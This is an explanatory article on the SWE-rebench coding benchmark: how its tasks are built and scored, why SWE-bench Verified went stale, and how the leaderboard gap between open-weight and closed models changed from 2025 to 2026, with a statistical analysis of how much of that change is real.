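# SWE-rebench and the gap between open-weight and closed coding models

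## What is SWE-rebench, and how does it test a model?

SWE-rebench is a benchmark that measures how well large language models repair software. Nebius, a cloud-computing company in Amsterdam, has run it since 2025. Its researchers keep collecting new bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a website where software projects store their code, and test a range of models on them under the same conditions. Because the tasks are recent, the answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

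The leaderboard ranks open-weight and closed models together. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, runs only on its developer's service or that of a licensed host. In the January 2026 notes on the leaderboard's page, SWE-rebench (2026), Nebius describes open models as catching up with powerful closed ones.

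A language model on its own only produces text. To repair software, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the output. The model and scaffold together are called a coding agent. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes the log of one session. A user of the Python library scikit-rf had noticed that a plotting function checked the variable x where it should have checked y. GPT-4.1 searched the code for the function, opened the file at the right line, corrected the faulty lines, ran the project's tests and submitted its work. It chose each step after receiving the output of the previous command.

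### Why a fixed test goes stale

SWE-rebench takes its format from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) and the pull request that resolved it (the code change the project's maintainers accepted). The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should still pass afterward.

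In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and leaked answers.

The evidence on faulty tests comes from an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

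- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the issue never mentioned. One task from the code checker Pylint required a function with the name `get_annotation`, so a working fix under any other name failed.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for extra functions. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
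- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

OpenAI picked these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the full set. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500.

To check for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, with instructions to draw out anything they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's identification number. Test tasks or their solutions had been in the models' training data, which is called contamination.

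Contamination makes the faulty tests more misleading. If a test requires a function name that the issue doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix passes, while one that reasons well from the issue alone can fail. Later scores are consistent with this. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, or 15 failures on 500 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 of those tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, so the model must have known or guessed many unstated requirements. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was at 96.4%. When scores are this close to 100%, the benchmark shows almost no gap between models, whatever the real difference, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new releases.

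### From pull requests to tasks

To address this, Nebius keeps replacing the tasks. That is too much work to do by hand, so Badertdinov and colleagues automated the collection. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. These came from more than 30,000 repositories (a project's code and its history), all with permissive licences and more than 75% Python code.

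They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had accepted it and marked the issue as resolved. The pull request had to change between 1 and 15 files, and to add or alter tests as well as other code. The issue's description had to be longer than ten characters. They also excluded pull requests that addressed several issues, which would have ruled out the SymPy task above. About 153,400 candidates remained. The pipeline then split each one into a test patch, with the changes to test files, and a solution patch, with everything else.

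A project's tests run only if the other software it needs is installed, and that software differs from project to project. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the installation recipes. It picked out the files most likely to contain instructions, such as the README, and used them to list the packages and commands needed. It wrote up to three recipes per task and revised a recipe when the error log showed a failure. This method produced a working installation for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The rest contributed no tasks, so the collection leans towards projects that a model can install from their documentation.

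In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, an interactive agent that could try commands and react to the results configured 8 on its first try, while a single written recipe configured 6. Three recipes per task also configured 8 and used less computation than the agent, and Nebius chose that method.

A candidate became a task only if its tests met three conditions:

- At least one test from the test patch failed on the old code.
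- Every test that had failed passed once the pipeline applied the solution patch.
- Every test that had passed before still passed afterwards.

These conditions show that the tests detect the problem and that the human fix solves it, but a different, equally correct fix might still fail. The resulting dataset has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

For SWE-bench Verified, human reviewers judged whether each issue was clear and each test was fair. Nebius trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to imitate those judgements, then used it to attach three labels to every task. The table below shows the results on 413 examples that Nebius held back from training. Its third column gives the accuracy of a program that always returns the more common answer.

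| Label | Accuracy | Always the commoner answer | Share of problem cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (more than an hour's work) | 81% | 76% | 71% |
| Correctness of the tests | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| Clarity of the issue | 79% | 80% | 20% |

The clarity label is nearly useless as a filter. Reviewers rated 329 of the 413 issues clear, so answering "clear" every time would have been right more often than the trained model was. The model found only a fifth of the unclear issues. It did better at labeling tests, but still missed more than half of the faulty ones.

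### The training set and the leaderboard

Most of these 21,336 tasks never appear on the leaderboard. Nebius published them for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the behavior that led to a pass more likely. The leaderboard launched with a selection of 294 tasks from 169 repositories.

Badertdinov and colleagues chose those 294 tasks with further filters. Each issue had to date from 2025, be in English and run to between 16 and 1,000 words. The reference fix could touch at most three files, contain at most 500 words and turn at most 50 tests from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests stopped early on the old code because a name did not exist yet, the fault in the Pylint example. The automatic difficulty label had to be low or moderate. They set no threshold for the clarity and test labels, so tasks with vague issues or unfair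 tests could still get through. The launch leaderboard tested small and medium repairs in Python, with no human check on each task.

The selection has grown since. Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, a packaged release for outside users, holds 860 Python tasks in monthly batches. Despite its name, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) is a second training set, not a new version of the leaderboard. It contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages from 3,617 repositories. This time an interactive agent installed the repositories, and three language models had to agree that an issue was clear enough for a task to be included.

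Nebius has also published the leaderboard tasks since July 2025. Any of them could therefore end up in the training data of a later model, so a task counts as fresh only for models released before it. Each leaderboard release covers a task window, the range of dates from which its tasks come, and a score appears in red if the window includes tasks from before the model's release. Red means that contamination was possible, not that anyone has found it. The rule also applies to models released after the window closes, such as GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March 2026 and which Nebius added to the table for February's tasks.

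### How Nebius runs and scores a model

Developers mostly reported their own SWE-bench scores, each using a scaffold they chose. Some of those scaffolds made repeated attempts and submitted the best one, so a high score could reflect the scaffold as much as the model. For SWE-rebench, Nebius runs every evaluation itself and gives all models the same minimal scaffold. The model writes out its reasoning and one command, receives the output, and repeats this until it submits. All models get the same instructions, and settings such as the degree of randomness follow each developer's recommendation. The context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) unless the model supports less.

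A shared scaffold makes the models comparable, but it does not isolate programming skill. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which writes code well in other tests, solved only 3.2% of the tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues read its logs and found that it often made up the terminal's replies or repeated the same formatting error until the session ended. Nebius says that SWE-rebench partly measures how well a model follows instructions within a structured framework, and concedes that a tailored scaffold could raise a given model's score. The table also includes finished products that use their own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Nebius highlights these in orange as reference points.

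The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Nebius runs each model five times on every task. Three figures sum up the results. The resolved rate is the share of tasks solved in a single run, averaged over the five runs. Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of the five. The standard error of the mean (SEM) expresses how much the score varies from run to run. Take an imaginary leaderboard with four tasks:

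| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| Task B | solved | solved | failed | solved | failed |
| Task C | failed | failed | solved | failed | failed |
| Task D | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Share solved | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The resolved rate is (50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 25) / 5 = 45%, or 9 of 20 attempts. Pass@5 is 75%, because the model solved three of the four tasks at least once and never solved task D. The SEM depends on how far each run is from the average. Four runs are 5 points above it and one is 20 points below, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 25 + 400 = 500. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 125, and the SEM is √(125 / 5) = 5 points.

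A small SEM means that five more runs on the same tasks would probably give a similar average. Different tasks might still give a quite different average, because the SEM doesn't account for which issues happened to fall in the window.

The resolved rate is the average of a model's five runs, but some websites that collect benchmark scores describe it incorrectly. According to LLM Reference's *SWE-rebench*, Nebius reports the best of the five runs, which in the example would be 50% instead of 45%. Nebius warns against that practice, and its own results are inconsistent with it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a resolved rate of 65.3% on the 57 tasks of February 2026. A single run over 57 tasks can give 64.9% (37 solved) or 66.7% (38 solved) but nothing in between, whereas 186 successes in 285 attempts over five runs give 65.3%.

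### Fresh tasks against SWE-bench Verified

To see whether SWE-bench Verified had inflated scores, Badertdinov and colleagues used the same scaffold to run seven open-weight models on that benchmark and on their own tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the newer tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
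| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Contamination would produce this pattern, and the authors suggest it as an explanation. But the two sets of tasks differ in the projects they come from as well as in age. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 well-known projects, including Django. A model that has read a lot about Django will find its way around the code more easily, even if it has never seen the fix. The fresh tasks come from a far wider range of projects and may simply be harder.

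They may also be worse specified. Human reviewers screened the older set, however imperfectly, while Nebius says its scores may be lower because nobody has confirmed that every task is solvable. In the V2 paper, Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks that an automatic check had passed as clean with tasks it had flagged for faults such as unstated names or reliance on outside web pages. Within three attempts, GLM-4.7 solved 34% of the clean tasks and 6% of the flagged ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%.

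Suppose that no model can solve a flawed task and that the two sets are otherwise alike. If 16% of the old tasks are flawed, the share that OpenAI's audit found, then 84% are sound. For flaws alone to explain DeepSeek-V3-0324's fall, only about 45% of the fresh tasks could be sound, and about 55% would have to be flawed. That share is high but not absurd, because human reviewers had faulted the tests in 180 of the 413 original SWE-bench examples that Nebius used to check its labels. But such flaws should lower every model's score by about the same proportion, and the falls range from 18% to 46%. Something that differs between models probably contributed too, and contamination is the obvious candidate. This is only a hint, because the scores at the bottom of the table are too low for their percentage falls to be reliable.

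The comparison also does not show whether leaked answers helped open-weight or closed models more, because Nebius compared only open-weight models across the two benchmarks and OpenAI tested only closed models for memorization.

### Changes since launch

Nebius has changed the test several times. At launch, every model had to write its commands as plain text in a set format, even if its developer had trained it to use tools through structured calls. Nebius added support for such calls on 12 June 2025. In September 2025, it left a GPT-5 result off the leaderboard because the result used an interface that carries a model's reasoning over from one step to the next, and the other reasoning models did not yet have the same advantage. In November 2025, it moved all OpenAI models to that interface.

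SWE-rebench announced its largest revision with the February 2026 tasks, making three changes. Nebius removed the demonstration, a worked example about prime numbers that had opened every session, because it judged that current models no longer need it. It also lifted the limit of 80 steps per task, which had once stopped weak models from repeating themselves but had begun to cut off capable ones. Qwen3-Coder-Next now averages about 154 turns per task. Finally, Nebius added interface descriptions to some tasks, giving the name, inputs and purpose of each function that the hidden tests call. These descriptions address the narrow tests that OpenAI had complained about, and they let Nebius include larger tasks without failing valid solutions for using a different function name. Any of the three changes could favour some models over others, which complicates comparisons over time.

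SWE-rebench stopped using monthly batches in spring 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a single batch of 110 Python tasks for March, April and part of May, and a plan to keep using larger batches. In July the benchmark expanded beyond Python. Badertdinov (2026), in *SWE-rebench-07-2026*, published 111 tasks from that month's leaderboard: 25 in Rust, 24 in TypeScript, 21 each in Go and Java, and 20 in Python. He describes them as hard, whereas the 2025 filters selected tasks of low to moderate difficulty. Resolved rates from 2025 and July 2026 therefore can't be compared to measure progress, even for the same model.

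## How close have open-weight models come on the leaderboard?

In February 2026, the best open-weight model on the leaderboard was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a resolved rate of 62.8%. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 65.3%. The gap was 2.5 percentage points, down from 12 on the December 2025 tasks.

Only models tested on the same tasks can be compared, because some batches are much harder than others. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 43.8% on the January 2026 tasks and 57.4% on the February tasks. The table therefore compares models within each task window. It leaves out products that use their own scaffolds, such as Claude Code.

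| Task window | Tasks | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 117 | GPT-4.1, 31.1% | DeepSeek-V3-0324, 21.7% | 9.4 |
| March–April 2025 | 105 | GPT-4.1, 26.7% | DeepSeek-V3-1226, 21.9% | 4.8 |
| December 2025 | 48 | Claude Opus 4.5, 63.3% | GLM-4.7, 51.3% | 12.0 |
| January 2026 | 48 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 51.7% | Kimi K2 Thinking, 43.8% | 7.9 |
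| February 2026 | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 65.3% | GLM-5, 62.8% | 2.5 |

The task counts in the first two rows are calculated from the pass@5 percentages, since each percentage must represent a whole number of tasks. The release notes for August to November 2025 name the leading models but give too few scores to calculate a gap.

### Spring 2025: a single closed model

Badertdinov and colleagues tested only one closed model, GPT-4.1, for the paper that introduced the benchmark. On tasks from March and April 2025, its resolved rate was 4.8 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3-1226, the December 2024 version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 led by more in pass@5, 39.0% to 31.4%. The best open-weight model outside the DeepSeek family was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with a resolved rate of 16.6%.

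The 4.8 points probably understate the gap, because the strongest closed models of the time are missing from the comparison. OpenAI released o3, a more capable reasoning model, two days after GPT-4.1. Nebius added o3 to the leaderboard in June, together with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and added Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of July.

The gap halved between the January 2025 tasks and the March–April tasks, even though the models were the same and the open-weight ones barely improved. GPT-4.1 was the only model that did noticeably worse on the later tasks, while both DeepSeek versions stayed near 20%.

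### Summer and autumn 2025

Three Chinese companies released large open-weight models in July 2025: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on the 11th, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B on the 22nd and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 on the 28th. By the end of the month, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "undeniable" that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs. Nebius added Qwen3-Coder to the leaderboard on 31 July, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 on 4 September.

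According to SWE-rebench's August notes, a September update of Kimi K2 raised its resolved rate from 34.6% to 42.3%, putting it "in the top 3 open-source models" (the notes use "open-source" for open-weight). Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, is listed "among the top performers", but without a score.

The September notes give two scores for GPT-5, a closed model. It reached 41.2% at medium reasoning effort in the run that Nebius kept off the leaderboard, and 36.3% at high effort under the standard setup. Kimi K2's 42.3% comes from a different month and different tasks, so it doesn't show that an open-weight model had caught up with GPT-5.

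The notes' other remarks from that autumn mostly put closed models ahead:

- In September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass@5, at 55.1%, and solved three tasks that no other model on the leaderboard solved. Among the cheapest models the two sides were level: OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1 both solved about 29% to 30%.
- In October, Claude Opus 4.5 took first place. Nebius described the closed GPT-5-Codex as "much more powerful" than MiniMax M2, an open-weight model that cost nearly as much per task.
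- In November, DeepSeek-V3.2 became the best open-weight model. The notes' leading group consisted of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all closed.

The December tasks were a better test of the summer models, some of which Nebius ran beside newer closed ones. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 38.3%, the updated Kimi K2 scored 38.4%, and GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, scored 40.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 63.3%. The open-weight models were therefore more than 20 points behind the best closed model at the end of the year, but these scores don't measure the gap in the summer because Opus 4.5 only came out in November.

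### December 2025: level with GPT-5.1-Codex, 12 points behind Opus

Z.ai's next model, GLM-4.7, solved 51.3% of the December tasks, 11 percentage points more than GLM-4.6 on the same tasks. The notes call it the strongest open-source model on the leaderboard, "ranking alongside closed models like GPT-5.1-codex".

That fairly describes GLM-4.7's rank, one place below GPT-5.1-Codex, which scored 54.6%. But GPT-5.1-Codex was well below the top. Eight closed entries scored higher than GLM-4.7, including GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and Opus 4.5 was 12 points ahead. GLM-4.7 did beat GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller closed models, which scored 44.3% at its high setting.

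The 12-point gap is the widest in the table, but in relative terms open-weight models were about as close as they had been in the spring. Scores were far lower then, which left less room for a gap in points. DeepSeek-V3-1226 had solved 82% as many tasks as GPT-4.1, and GLM-4.7 later solved 81% as many as Opus 4.5, a much stronger model for its time than GPT-4.1.

Model settings also made a large difference to some December scores. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b rose from 22.7% to 37.0%. The notes describe this as "nearly doubling", though the increase is closer to two thirds. GPT-5.2 gained much less, rising from 59.4% at medium effort to 61.5% at the highest setting. An open-weight model run at its default setting can therefore score well below its best.

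### January 2026: "catching up"

On January's 48 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting tied for first among the models at 51.7%, according to the news site AI-RADAR (2026). Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 52.9%. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2 Thinking at 43.8%, followed by GLM-5 at 42.1%, Qwen3-Coder-Next at 40.0% and MiniMax M2.5 at 39.6%.

In the notes for this release, SWE-rebench states that "open-source models are catching up with powerful closed-source models". Neither of the two closed models it names, GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.5, led the table. Kimi K2 Thinking had already caught up with Opus 4.5, as both scored 43.8%, but Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, was 7.9 points ahead of them.

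The tie with Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same two models were almost 23 points apart a month earlier. On the December tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 63.3% and Kimi K2 Thinking 40.5%. Something about the January tasks suited Kimi better or Opus worse, so the comparison depends heavily on which month's tasks are used.

The order changes again on Pass@5, where Qwen3-Coder-Next was in the top two even though its resolved rate was more than 11 points below the leaders'. It could solve many of the tasks but did not do so reliably.

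### February 2026: 2.5 points

The gap was narrowest in February, when GLM-5 finished behind only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (64.4%). It tied with GPT-5.4 and was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.7%). Over all 285 attempts, GLM-5 had seven fewer successes than Opus 4.6.

Other open-weight models came close too. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.9%, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 59.9%, and Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, scored 59.6%. Nine open-weight models scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the two closed models used for comparison in the January notes. SWE-rebench describes the top models as "separated by small gaps".

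GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 were both already on the January leaderboard, 9.6 points apart, so a new open-weight model did not cause the drop from 7.9 points to 2.5. Between the January and February leaderboards, the tasks changed, and a revision of the test changed the conditions under which the models ran. The ranking of open-weight models also shifted. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January, which the notes described as a "clear split", but trailed it by 1.1 in February.

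Progress among open-weight models is easier to establish, because old and new ones ran on the same February tasks. Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the best available in July 2025, scored 44.7%. GLM-5 scored 18 points higher. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.1, which Nebius added in April, did not improve on GLM-5, scoring 62.7%.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The resolved rate depends on both how many tasks a model can solve at all and how often it succeeds on those tasks. The February notes have enough detail to separate these two factors for three models.

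| Model | Solved at least once | Resolved rate | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 of 57 (70.2%) | 65.3% | 34 of 57 (59.6%) |
| GLM-5 | 40 of 57 (70.2%) | 62.8% | 30 of 57 (52.6%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 of 57 (73.7%) | 60.9% | 24 of 57 (42.1%) |

GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 each solved 40 tasks at least once in five runs. Of those 40, Opus 4.6 failed six in some runs, and GLM-5 failed ten. GLM-5 therefore ties Opus 4.6 on pass@5, but trails by 2.5 points on resolved rate and by 7 points if a task counts only when all five runs succeed.

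DeepSeek-V3.2 is the more extreme case. The number of tasks it solved at least once was two higher than Opus 4.6's, but the number it solved on every attempt was ten lower. Closed models also differ from each other in reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved as many tasks at least once as Opus 4.6, but its resolved rate was 4.6 points lower.

Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. A developer who can run a model five times and recognise the correct result gets something close to pass@5, but a developer with a new bug may have no tests to identify that result. Someone who lets an agent work unsupervised needs it to succeed on the first attempt, and there Opus 4.6 had a clearer lead than the headline gap suggests.

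By pass@5 alone, open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones in February. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model that month, solved 43 tasks at least once, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42. In December, Opus 4.5 had solved 38 of 48 tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 had solved 33.

### The releases since March 2026

Nebius tested newer models on the 110 tasks from spring 2026, including the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. It planned to add DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini Flash 3.5. News coverage of the release names these models without giving their scores, so it doesn't show whether February's narrow gap held on twice as many tasks.

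According to Daily News' *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came first in July's multilingual release, with a resolved rate of 62.9% and a pass@5 of 81.1%. The article mentions only open-weight models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and several from Alibaba's Qwen series. Without a closed model's score on the same tasks, this result can't be used to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models.

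Daily News also reports that GLM-5.2 passed tasks "in all five languages" 39.6% of the time. This is probably a misreading, since each task is in one language. The figure equals 44 of the 111 tasks, which GLM-5.2 most likely solved in all five runs. It solved 90 at least once, so it failed at least one run on about half of the tasks it could solve. In February, GLM-5 had mixed results on only a quarter of its tasks, though those were all in Python and probably easier.

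One test outside the leaderboard compares open-weight and closed models in five languages. While checking the quality of their second training set, Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models three times each on 300 tasks, 60 per language. They used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The table gives the average share of tasks solved per run for five of the models.

| Model | Type | Python | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Scala | All |
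|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 36.1% | 26.7% | 15.0% | 28.9% | 19.4% | 25.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | open-weight | 27.2% | 26.1% | 17.2% | 24.4% | 11.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 25.6% | 25.0% | 11.7% | 21.1% | 7.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 23.3% | 24.4% | 12.2% | 21.7% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | closed | 20.6% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 21.7% | 7.2% | 17.0% |

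Opus 4.5 led GLM-4.7 by 3.9 points overall. The lead was nearly 9 points in Python and almost nothing in JavaScript, and GLM-4.7 was ahead in Go. GLM-4.7 beat both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, even though each had outscored it by at least 8 points on the leaderboard's December tasks. It was also ahead of both models in Python, so the extra languages don't explain the change.

The scaffold or the tasks may have suited GLM-4.7. The tasks came from a training set that goes back to 2014, so any of the models could have seen some of the fixes, and some tasks in that set are faulty. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the gap than a leaderboard release on fresh tasks. But they show that the same open-weight model can rank differently against the same closed models when the test changes.

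## How much of the narrowing is real?

The February 2026 gap of 2.5 percentage points amounts to 1.4 tasks out of 57. If GLM-5 had solved two more tasks in every run, it would have led the leaderboard. With so few tasks, the size of the gap depends heavily on which issues Nebius happened to collect that month.

### The margin of error

The published SEMs are small, at 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 and 0.86 for GLM-5. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is therefore √(0.66² + 0.86²) ≈ 1.1 points. Opus 4.6 leads by more than twice that, so it would probably still lead if Nebius ran both models again on the same 57 tasks.

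The SEM does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If the 57 tasks are a random draw from a large pool, and a model can solve a share p of that pool, its score on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For Opus 4.6 this is √(0.653 × 0.347 / 57) = 0.063, or 6.3 points. Averaging five runs lowers it only to about 6 points, because Opus 4.6 had the same result in all five runs on 51 of the 57 tasks. Two standard errors either side of its score is a range of about 53% to 77%.

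Both models were tested on the same 57 tasks, which measures the gap between their scores more precisely than giving each model its own set of 57. With separate sets, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points. Five impossible issues in a month's batch would lower both scores by about 9 points but leave the gap unchanged, because only tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect it. If such tasks make up a share d of the n tasks and the scores differ by Δ, the standard error of the gap in a single run is √((d − Δ²)/n).

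*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists such disagreements between pairs of coding agents on SWE-bench tasks. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 disagreed on 12% of the tasks, and GLM-4.6 and GLM-5 on 28%. With 57 tasks, these rates give standard errors of 4.6 and 7.0 points, which averaging five runs reduces by up to about a point. Even with the lowest resulting error, February's result is compatible with anything from a 10-point lead for Opus 4.6 to a 5-point lead for GLM-5.

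### The same models in January and February

GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 were 9.6 points apart in January and 2.5 in February, after Nebius changed both the tasks and the rules of the test. The table below also includes seven other models with known scores for both months. Its January scores come from AI-RADAR, except those for GLM-4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026).

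| Model | Type | January | February | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | open-weight | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | open-weight | 41.3% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | open-weight | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | open-weight | 40.0% | 54.4% | 14.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open-weight | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
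| GPT-5.2 (medium) | closed | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 47.1% | 60.0% | 12.9 |

The closed models in the table each gained about 13 points, while the open-weight models gained 17 on average. The new tasks and rules therefore seem to have suited open-weight models somewhat better, though not all of them. Kimi K2 Thinking, the best open-weight model in January, was 7.9 points behind Opus 4.6 in both months, and the headline gap narrowed because GLM-5 overtook Kimi.

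Chance alone could explain GLM-5's gain on Opus 4.6. The gap narrowed by 7.1 points from one month to the next, but that change has a standard error of roughly 6 to 10 points because each month's gap has its own margin of error.

The old limit of 80 steps per task may also have contributed. In October 2025 SWE-rebench reported that GLM-4.6 hit the limit about twice as often as GLM-4.5, and suggested that a higher limit might raise its score. After Nebius removed the limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about 84 turns per task and Step-3.5-Flash about 98, so the old limit would have cut off many of their sessions. GLM-5 used 2.2 million tokens per task against 1.3 million for Opus 4.6, which suggests that its sessions also run longer.

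Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Nebius doubled the limit for GPT-5 at high effort in September 2025, the resolved rate rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which takes more turns than any other model SWE-rebench singles out, gained barely more than the closed models.

Claude Code provides a rough check on the combined effect of the rules. It runs Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own scaffold, so the step limit and worked example in Nebius's scaffold never applied to it. Its score rose 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%, while Opus 4.6 in Nebius's scaffold rose 13.6 points. If easier tasks had caused the whole rise, the two should have gained about the same amount. The new rules probably account for a good part of the rise in Nebius's scaffold, although Claude Code may have had web search in January. Nebius mentions turning it off in February but doesn't say whether it was off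 the month before.

Nebius could separate the causes by rerunning the January tasks under the new rules. Without that, the best estimate of the gap from the leaderboard comes from pooling the two months. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 310 of 525 attempts (59.0%) and GLM-5 in 280 (53.3%), a gap of 5.7 points.

In three comparisons elsewhere, Opus 4.6 led GLM-5 by more than it did in February. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI ran both models with mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.6 scored 78.2% to GLM-5's 71.4%. With that many tasks, the standard error of the 6.8-point gap is only about 2 points, though leaked answers may have helped either model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports 77.6% for Opus 4.6 and 73.6% for GLM-5. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, where models answer questions about a codebase instead of repairing it, Opus 4.6 scored 30.0 and GLM-5 scored 20.5.

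### Objections to the leaderboard

Nebius ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort in February, which could understate the best closed score. But GPT-5.2's highest setting added only 2.1 points on December's tasks and 0.7 on January's. Adding 2.1 points to its February score would put it at 66.5%, ahead of Opus 4.6, and widen the gap to 3.7 points.

Developers tune closed models for their own products, so the minimal scaffold that all models share on SWE-rebench might lower closed models' scores. February's results show no sign of this. Claude Code scored 6.9 points below Opus 4.6 in Nebius's scaffold, and Codex scored 4.5 points below GPT-5.4. But these products sometimes stop to ask the user a question, which ends an unattended run without any code change. Their lower scores therefore don't prove that the minimal scaffold gets the best performance from the models.

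A test with two general-purpose scaffolds gives more reason for concern. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, the open-weight GLM-5 solved 22.9% of the tasks and the closed GPT-5.2 solved 21.8%. With OpenHands, which has more elaborate tools, GLM-5 reached 36.5% and GPT-5.2 reached 41.2%. But Gemini 3 Pro, another closed model, fell from 26.5% to 19.4% with OpenHands.

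The leading pair, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, are unlikely to have trained on the fixes for these tasks, because Nebius added both models on 13 February and the task window opened on 1 February. GLM-5.1 came later and could in principle have trained on them, but it scored no higher than GLM-5.

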